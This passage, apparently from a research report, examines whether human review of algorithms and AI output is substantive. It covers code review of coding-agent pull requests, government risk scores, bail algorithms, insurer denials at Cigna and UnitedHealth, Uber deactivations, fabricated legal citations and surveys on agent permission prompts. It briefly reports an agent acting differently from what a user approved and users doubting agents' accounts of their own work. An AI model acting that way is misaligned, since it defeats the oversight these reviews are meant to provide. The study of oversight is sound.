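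Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserves more trust, been overloaded, or fallen into the habit of approving. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

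But the number of problems a reviewer mentions depends on the code as well as on how carefully the reviewer looked. If agents began to write better code, an equally careful reviewer would approve more and comment less. The four main agents in the study all received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which suggests that better code isn't the whole explanation. However, each person's experience grows as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

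In the same repositories, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general. They were responding to something about the agents' work, though they may have been right to do so.

The approval rate here is also calculated per review, not per pull request. If a reviewer comments twice on a change and then approves it, the rate for that change is one in three. If the reviewer comments only once before approving, the rate is one in two, although the change is approved in both cases.

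The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The increase could reflect a growing backlog, and these times do not measure how long anyone spent reading.

A follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habituation. It examined 10,104 comments and found that they did not become shorter, less varied, less specific or less likely to ask for an action as reviewers gained experience. Reviewers who had stopped thinking might be expected to write vaguer comments. However, the result would also fit reviewers who examined some changes as closely as ever and approved others without commenting.

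Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approve more and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that fewer changes go unreviewed can both be true. Approvals are decided within a review, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review happened at all. Most of the drop in unreviewed changes also came after the period that Yu and colleagues studied. More changes may now get a reviewer while each review has become lighter.

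Lighter review would matter less if agents' code were no worse than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely. But the agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, so the comparison can't show whether they would do as well on harder work. It includes only merged changes, so it also can't show how many bad ones reviewers stopped, and it misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

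### Reading that leaves no record

None of these studies can detect when a person reads code without writing anything. A developer who works alone with an agent may examine every line on their own computer, test the change, then submit and merge it at once. GitHub's record of that pull request can look the same as if the developer had never opened the file. The studies can also overcount review, because a colleague who writes "lgtm" after a glance counts as a human reviewer.

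In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) set out to test industry reports that 80 percent of pull requests receive no human comments once a project uses AI review. Among agents' pull requests that had comments but no formal verdict, projects merged 45 percent of those with only AI comments and 68 percent of those with only human comments. The researchers conclude that AI tools cannot replace human reviewers, but the difference does not show that human comments improved the code, because people may comment mainly on changes they already want. Projects still merged 127 pull requests with only AI comments, and the comments cannot show whether anyone read the code before merging.

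## Officials and judges with risk scores

Public agencies usually record the score, the official's decision and something about what the person scored did next. These records don't show whether anyone read the evidence, but researchers can use them to measure how often officials depart from a score and to estimate whether the departures were right.

### How often officials change a score

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer and picked from preset answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points and showed staff the resulting profile. It put 2 percent of people in the first profile,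 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, whose members could apply for very little.

Staff changed fewer than one profile in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon. They did not necessarily trust the software. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44 percent of them called it useless for their everyday work in an official evaluation. Many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. An adviser who has learnt which answers lead to which profile can also choose answers to get a particular one, and the file will then record an accepted score. The count of overrides therefore leaves out any influence staff had before the software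 calculated the profile.

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police officers answer questions in the VioGén system, which returns a risk level. Officers can raise the level by hand, then choose protection measures to match it. At the lowest levels they discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

A 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that officers kept VioGén's automatic result in 95 percent of cases. The same figure appears in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that the Eticas foundation conducted after the Spanish ministry did not act on its offers of an internal one. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk level in 5 percent of cases, and less often when they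 feel overworked. The later reports may be repeating the 2014 result, so the three figures may not be separate measurements.

As with permission prompts, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that nobody is checking, so the 95 percent isn't enough to support Eticas's conclusion that the decision is being left to an algorithm. If only 2 percent of the automatic levels were too low, officers who raised 5 percent could have corrected every one. The drop under heavy workloads is more worrying, because a busy officer's cases are not obviously less dangerous than anyone else's.

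In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low-risk score for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). The case shows how much can depend on a single decision to accept a score, but not how often officers accept bad ones, since even a well-calibrated system will give low scores to some women who are later attacked. The Star also reports that VioGén, the system that produced the score, has reduced repeat attacks overall.

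Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Justice professionals make the final parole decision and are free to disagree with the tool, but their evaluations seem to match it in "the great majority" of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That phrase is too vague to compare with the Polish and Spanish percentages. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo has studied the tool, and his research summary, ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter without the tool, but their recorded evaluations mostly agree with it, some of them may be adjusting their evaluations to match it.

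AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that Basque police assess the risk of partner violence with a 20-question questionnaire worth up to 48 points, and that the result goes to the judge as evidence in every case. A judge who agrees with the police may therefore be relying on the same score rather than giving an independent opinion.

### When rejecting takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case immigration staff should act on next, and how. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the manuals, staff who rejected a recommendation had to tick boxes and write an explanation. Staff who accepted one did not have to explain their decision. They clicked a button and confirmed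 that they had updated the case on other systems.

The Home Office described the arrangement differently in its submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information regulator. It said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate. It also said that accepting a recommendation triggers nothing by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. The Commissioner accepted this account in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), citing partly redacted user guides.

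Both accounts can be true. Accepting leads to some extra data entry, but people may well find typing a case number less of a burden than giving the justification that rejecting requires. The ICO was deciding a freedom-of-information dispute, in which it let the Home Office keep the redactions. It did not need to find out how often staff reject anything, so its notice is evidence only of nominal review. The Home Office said it checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, but this does not check how people apply them. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, still calls the tool "opaque".

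IPIC's rules also exclude some cases altogether. If a rule wrongly excludes a case, IPIC makes no recommendation about it, so even a careful caseworker has none to reject.

People don't always follow a score, even when overriding it takes extra work. A 2011 law in Kentucky made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. A judge has more standing to ignore a default than a Polish job adviser whose manager discourages overrides, and probably finds it easier to write a reason.

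### The missing outcome

A risk score predicts what people will do if the authorities do not intervene. Records can therefore show whether the prediction was correct only in cases where the authorities did not intervene.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial. The judge releases 70 and detains the other 30. Of the 70, 14 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Nobody can observe how many of the 30 would have done the same if released, and the court's files would look the same whatever the number. If it is 12, the judge prevented 12 cases of misconduct but detained 18 people needlessly, whereas if it is three, the judge detained 27 people needlessly.

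Detained defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat made in the courtroom. A solution that assumes the two groups would have behaved alike would ignore the knowledge that is supposed to make a human reviewer worth having.

Protective decisions have a similar problem. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk level and no attack follows, the protection may have worked or she may never have needed it. Likewise, no one could tell from the Polish files whether training would have helped someone whose profile made them ineligible for it.

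### Screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records. The default is to investigate the highest-risk reports, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

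The researchers didn't need to know what would have happened to each child, because they could compare the score shown with the recalculated score, which a working model would have displayed. But the recalculated score is still only the model's estimate. The study therefore shows that people resisted a broken model, and provides much less evidence about whether they can tell when a working model is mistaken about a family.

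The screeners could have produced this result without noticing that anything was wrong. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, and someone who ignored the score and judged each report on that evidence would also have agreed with the wrong scores less often. The screeners did take the score into account, since their decisions changed after the county introduced the tool. But they seem to have kept giving weight to their own reading of the case, which is what an agency wants from a reviewer whether or not the reviewer ever suspects a fault.

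A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), measured racial disparities instead. It calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose reports led to an investigation. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The overrides made decisions more equal, but this doesn't show that each one was correct.

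Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in another American child-protection agency, comes closer to measuring what happened to the children. Social workers had a risk score for some reports and not for others, and children in the group with scores had about 30 percent fewer hospitalisations for injury. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anybody investigated the family, so this outcome is missing for far fewer children. The trial supports giving scores to people who can overrule them, but it doesn't by itself show how good the individual overrides were, because the comparison was with people who had no score.

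### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

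Courts assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this to fill in the missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour after release indicates how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Cases of misconduct per 100 defendants |
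|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 20% | 14.0 |
| 80% | 22% | 17.6 |
| 90% | 24% | 21.6 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 26% | 26.0 |

No judge releases everybody, so the last row is extrapolated from the trend in the others. It implies that about 26 of every 100 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released. Of the 70 defendants one judge released, 14 committed misconduct, which leaves about 12 among the 30 detained. Detaining 30 people at random would have included only about eight who would commit misconduct, so this judge has some skill. The algorithm might still do better. Researchers can use lenient judges in the same way to estimate how many of the 30 defendants with the highest scores would have committed misconduct. If the number is 15, detaining those 30 instead would have prevented about three more cases.

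This comparison holds the number of detentions fixed, so it measures only whether a judge detained the right people, not how strict or lenient the judge was. Its weak point is the extrapolation, which matters less the closer the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone. The measure is also narrow, because it counts releasing a riskier defendant to keep a family housed as a mistake, even though the judge may not consider it one.

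Judges who override at random may study the file, form a view and use their power to change the outcome, yet still add nothing to accuracy. Unlike reviewers who click "approve" without reading, they get as far as the last of the six steps that a successful correction needs.

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and that the others reacted too strongly to striking events. An average over all the judges would hide this difference. A court that removed everyone's discretion would lose the good overrides too. To keep only the good ones, it would have to identify the better judges, which takes many cases per judge.

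### Giving judges the score at random

A third approach is to withhold the score from judges in some cases, chosen at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, and report the results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge could require cash bail or release the defendant on a signed promise to return. In a random subset of the 1,891 cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on the defendant's age and criminal history.

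Randomisation removes much of the missing-outcome problem without any extrapolation. Imagine 1,000 cases in each group, with these invented results:

| | Released, no misconduct | Released, misconduct | Cash bail required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge without the score | 550 | 150 | 300 |
| Judge with the score | 560 | 140 | 300 |

In each group, some number of people, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided which cases got a score. The judge required bail needlessly from *N* − 550 people without the score and *N* − 560 with it, which is ten fewer people whatever *N* is. The method can therefore compare two ways of deciding, even though it can't measure how many mistakes either one makes in total.

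In the actual trial, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The trial had too few cases to rule out a small effect. A judge who regularly sees scores may also apply what they learn from them to cases without scores, which would shrink the measured difference between the two groups of cases.

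Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed the same experiment further in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) and found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. They also estimated how the algorithm would have done without a judge. When the algorithm would have released someone from whom the judge demanded bail, nobody could observe the result of that release, so they could only calculate a range of possible results for those cases. Even so, the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It also recommended unnecessary bail more often for non-white defendants than for white defendants.

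### Why the studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied would have done better to follow the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it in Dane County would have made decisions worse. Different courts, judges and algorithms could explain this, as could the way each study made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to choose whom to detain but kept each judge's own number of detentions. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, including how many people would be subject to bail. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make more mistakes if its cut-off is too strict.

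If a risk score ranks people well but the cut-off is bad, an agency can fix this by moving the cut-off once for everybody. Asking each judge to correct it case by case may lead them to replace the ranking with their own as well, and most judges rank people less accurately than the score does.

The child-welfare and bail results conflict less than they appear to. The screeners faced scores that were wrong because of faulty inputs, and they could check them against the caller's account and the family's records. Many bail judges overruled a system that worked as designed, often because of details that seemed important to them but predicted little. Reviewers with independent evidence about a case can correct a faulty system's errors, but those who have roughly the same facts as a working system, and weigh them less consistently, will tend to make its decisions worse. This explanation also fits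 the better bail judges, who seem to have done better because they had relevant information that the algorithm didn't.

Spanish officers raise 5 percent of VioGén's risk levels. They may likewise be adding what the victim told them in person, or reacting to whichever story was most shocking. The ministry could begin to find out which by comparing officers who handle similar cases but raise the level at different rates, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. It would also have to account for the protection women receive, because when a woman is given an alarm button and comes to no harm, the files don't show whether she needed it.

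## What investigators and courts found behind the signature

Most records of human review contain the reviewer's decision but little about how the reviewer reached it. Journalists, courts and regulators have sometimes obtained more, such as internal spreadsheets, performance targets or accounts from reviewers.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company, had signed the denial letter. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons, so the signature implied that a doctor had reviewed van Terheyden's claim.

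ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of these reviews and published their findings in March 2023. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

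PxDx software checks a billed procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. Former employees said that doctors received the mismatches in batches and signed the denials without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna had a financial reason to keep the review short. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often paid the claims instead. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. Conventional reviews of those denials, at $200 each, would have cost over $3.5 million, so the saving depended on doctors doing very little.

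Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process applies only after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also said most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, and these denials make up less than 1 percent of its claims. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

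Much of this reply is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 300,000 denials were less than 1 percent of the total, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. The software's simplicity also doesn't show whether doctors reviewed anything. Code-matching software rarely misapplies its own rule, so a doctor adds little by rechecking the same two codes. The mistakes worth catching come from wrong codes and unusual patients, and finding them often requires the patient's file.

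Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had used the test to establish the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna's doctors also worked under time pressure when reviewing decisions that a person had prepared. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, a medical director who checked denials recommended by nurses. Day caught serious mistakes, including a nurse's recommendation to refuse a neck ultrasound for a patient whose injury was in the hip. Some colleagues pasted in the nurse's wording and moved on, a habit known as "click and close". Cigna's monthly dashboard listed four minutes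 for a request to approve treatment in advance, and managers threatened to dismiss Day unless her productivity score rose to at least 70 percent. The reporters reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors with a formula that does not measure whether decisions were right. It multiplies each doctor's cases by the listed times and divides by the hours worked.

Cigna replied that it does not tolerate rubber-stamping and that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It said the listed times were averages, not limits, and that doctors in a hurry would find it quicker to approve everything. Day and another former medical director said denying was quicker because the nurses had already written the text.

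Customers sued Cigna over PxDx in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the suit can cover all affected customers, and the court has set the trial for November 2027. For now, the 1.2-second figure rests on leaked records that Cigna disputes.

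### UnitedHealth's target for agreement

Managers at UnitedHealth allegedly discouraged staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of the traditional public programme. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose software, nH Predict, projects how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it uses the projection only as "a guide".

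The news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the projection. If it applied to an average, an employee who gave one patient an extra week had to cut about a week in total from other patients' stays.

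Under such a goal, an employee could read the whole file, conclude that the patient needs another week, and still have good reason to accept the projected date. Records of how long the review took would look fine, even though the employee had little real power to change the outcome.

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on three large insurers based partly on their internal documents. UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9 percent of advance requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The insurance broker NFP summarises the report as finding that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in denials. The timing is consistent with that, but a denial rate doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the requests. UnitedHealth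 said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals". It also claims that the software has an error rate of over 90 percent, based on how often appeals succeed, but estimates that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. As with content moderation, the people who appeal are a small, self-selected group, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other denials.

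In February 2025 a judge let part of the suit proceed, and on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include records of whether the company designed the software to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reports. In August the two sides were still arguing over preliminary matters. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) asks the court to reject UnitedHealth's request to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. No court has yet decided whether the 1 percent goal existed or how it affected patients.

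### Uber's reviewers in Cracow

A court did rule on the quality of human review after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two employees on its risk team then made the decision. Uber's internal protocols required the employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted that people had made the decisions.

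On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the employees' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated under EU data protection law.

The judges had no record of what the employees looked at or for how long, and relied instead on what Uber failed to produce. Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its risk team in Cracow had spoken to a blocked driver and considered the conversation in its decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court found human involvement plausible for the fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed before deactivating the account.

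Cigna's leaked records are evidence that its doctors did almost nothing, whereas the court found only that Uber had not proved its employees did enough. Uber's employees may have studied every case and kept no useful record of it. An interview is also better evidence that a driver had a hearing than that the decision was right.

The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a court later penalised Uber for not giving two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. Uber had supplied more information about the human review the appeal court had dismissed.

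In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for blocking drivers with no human involvement. It found that Uber had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber says that it will appeal, that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

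### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says, whatever tool produced the text. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

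The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what appeared to be copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000, more for defending the fakes than for the original mistake. Later courts have also considered how lawyers responded. According to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

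If a filing cites an invented case, that is close to proof that the person who signed it never looked the case up, because there was nothing to find. A Cigna denial letter, by contrast, reads the same whether the doctor spent one second or one hour on the claim. Court filings also go to an opponent who has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can look up a citation in a free database. If the cited case is real but doesn't support the argument, it is harder to show that the lawyer failed to check it, since the lawyer may have read and misunderstood it.

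These subtler mistakes may be common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that AI tools built for legal research hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers. They counted answers that cited real sources that did not support what the tool said, so this is not the rate of invented cases.

The number of new cases in the database is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools. If that is right, lawyers may be no more careful than before. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-written briefs a year without checking the citations. If better tools cut the share of briefs containing an invented case from one in 200 to one in 1,000, the number of such briefs would fall from 500 to 100 without any increase in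 checking.

Charlotin himself thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The database can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

### Twenty seconds for a military target

The most serious allegation is among the hardest to verify. The Israeli army says its rules require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

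In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an AI system called Lavender, which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

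If this account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a militant. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. Sampling the output was a reasonable way to estimate the base error rate, but finding one name in ten wrong was a strong argument for more review. With lives at stake, even hours spent on each target would have been justified.

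The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Neither the officers nor the army provided logs of how long reviewers took. The 20-second figure is one person's recollection and is weaker evidence than Cigna's spreadsheet.

### Which cases come to light

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that a doctor examines every denial. Internal records can also show why a check failed. Letting reviewers approve 50 denials with one click could produce the same approval rate as penalizing them for disagreeing with a projection, but the two problems need different remedies.

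Cases like these can't show how common cursory review is, because the worst examples are the most likely to become public. An employee has more reason to leak a spreadsheet showing 1.2 seconds a case than one showing ten minutes, and an editor has more reason to publish it. Patients sue over denials, not over payments the insurer should have refused.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use human reviewers, and at 20 of them the reviewers check almost nothing. If outsiders investigate and report on one in ten of those 20 and one in 1,000 of the rest, the public will learn about two of the 20 and about one of the others. Two-thirds of the known cases would involve reviewers who check almost nothing, although only 2 percent of organisations have that problem. Mediocre review, such as spending 30 seconds on a file that needs three minutes, would hardly ever be reported, even if it did more harm in total.

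Leaks and interviews can also distort the picture of a single organisation, because the source chooses what to share. Cigna dismissed Day as a "disgruntled former employee". Lawsuits reduce this problem by forcing a company to disclose documents that neither its critics nor its press office selected, but a settlement can keep them from the public.

The number of known cases depends heavily on how easily outsiders can check the work. Lawyers are known to have relied on invented material in more than 800 cases, while only a handful of insurers have been exposed. Court filings are usually public, unlike patients' claims, so these counts don't show that lawyers check their work less carefully than insurers' doctors do.

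## What reviewers say, look at and understand

Logs and leaked records show what reviewers did with an item, but rarely what they noticed or understood, so researchers have questioned reviewers, tracked their eye movements and tested them on work they had accepted. Most of this research concerns programmers.

### Answering permission prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle a prompt.

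| What respondents said they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---:|
| Read the request carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

On another question, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully. Some of them may be strict about which folders an agent can use but skim individual prompts. Even so, how careful respondents appear depends heavily on how researchers word the question.

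Most respondents said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk. About 77 percent look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the risk clear. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

Trust and time pressure reduce scrutiny. A third of respondents had become less careful about prompts over time, and 32 percent watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and shipped the code if it worked in a test.

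In the full survey, 73 percent said they fully understood how their agent behaves, yet 63 percent had doubts about whether agents do what they claim to be doing. The interviews suggest an explanation. People felt they understood what they could see, such as changed files, but were less sure how the agent decides when to ask permission, where their data goes, or what instructions its sub-agents follow when several work at once. Fifty-eight percent wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity. But 42 percent already sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it partway, because they are tired or busy or there is too much of it, so such a log might go unread too.

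Sixty-two percent of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. People may not keep to such limits when they face an actual prompt, since participants in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had earlier ruled out.

The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

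### Surveys of unchecked work

Much larger surveys cover other occupations, but their headline figures are easy to misread. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The survey asked how often they had ever done so, and the 66 percent includes people who did it once or twice. Thirty-four percent answered "never", 24 percent "rarely" and 42 percent "sometimes" or more often.

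In the same survey, 56 percent said they always or most of the time verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. A person who checks nine outputs in ten can truthfully give both answers. The survey is therefore good evidence that most users have sometimes skipped the check, but not that two-thirds of AI output goes unchecked.

The sample is unusually broad. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events*. Although the survey was anonymous, the researchers suspect that people understated their careless use of AI to look better.

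Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use of AI (63 percent against 46 percent), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used it. But they were also more likely to say they regularly engage critically with AI (53 percent against 40 percent). Perhaps they check more on some tasks and less on others, or have learnt to recognise careless use and so report more of it.

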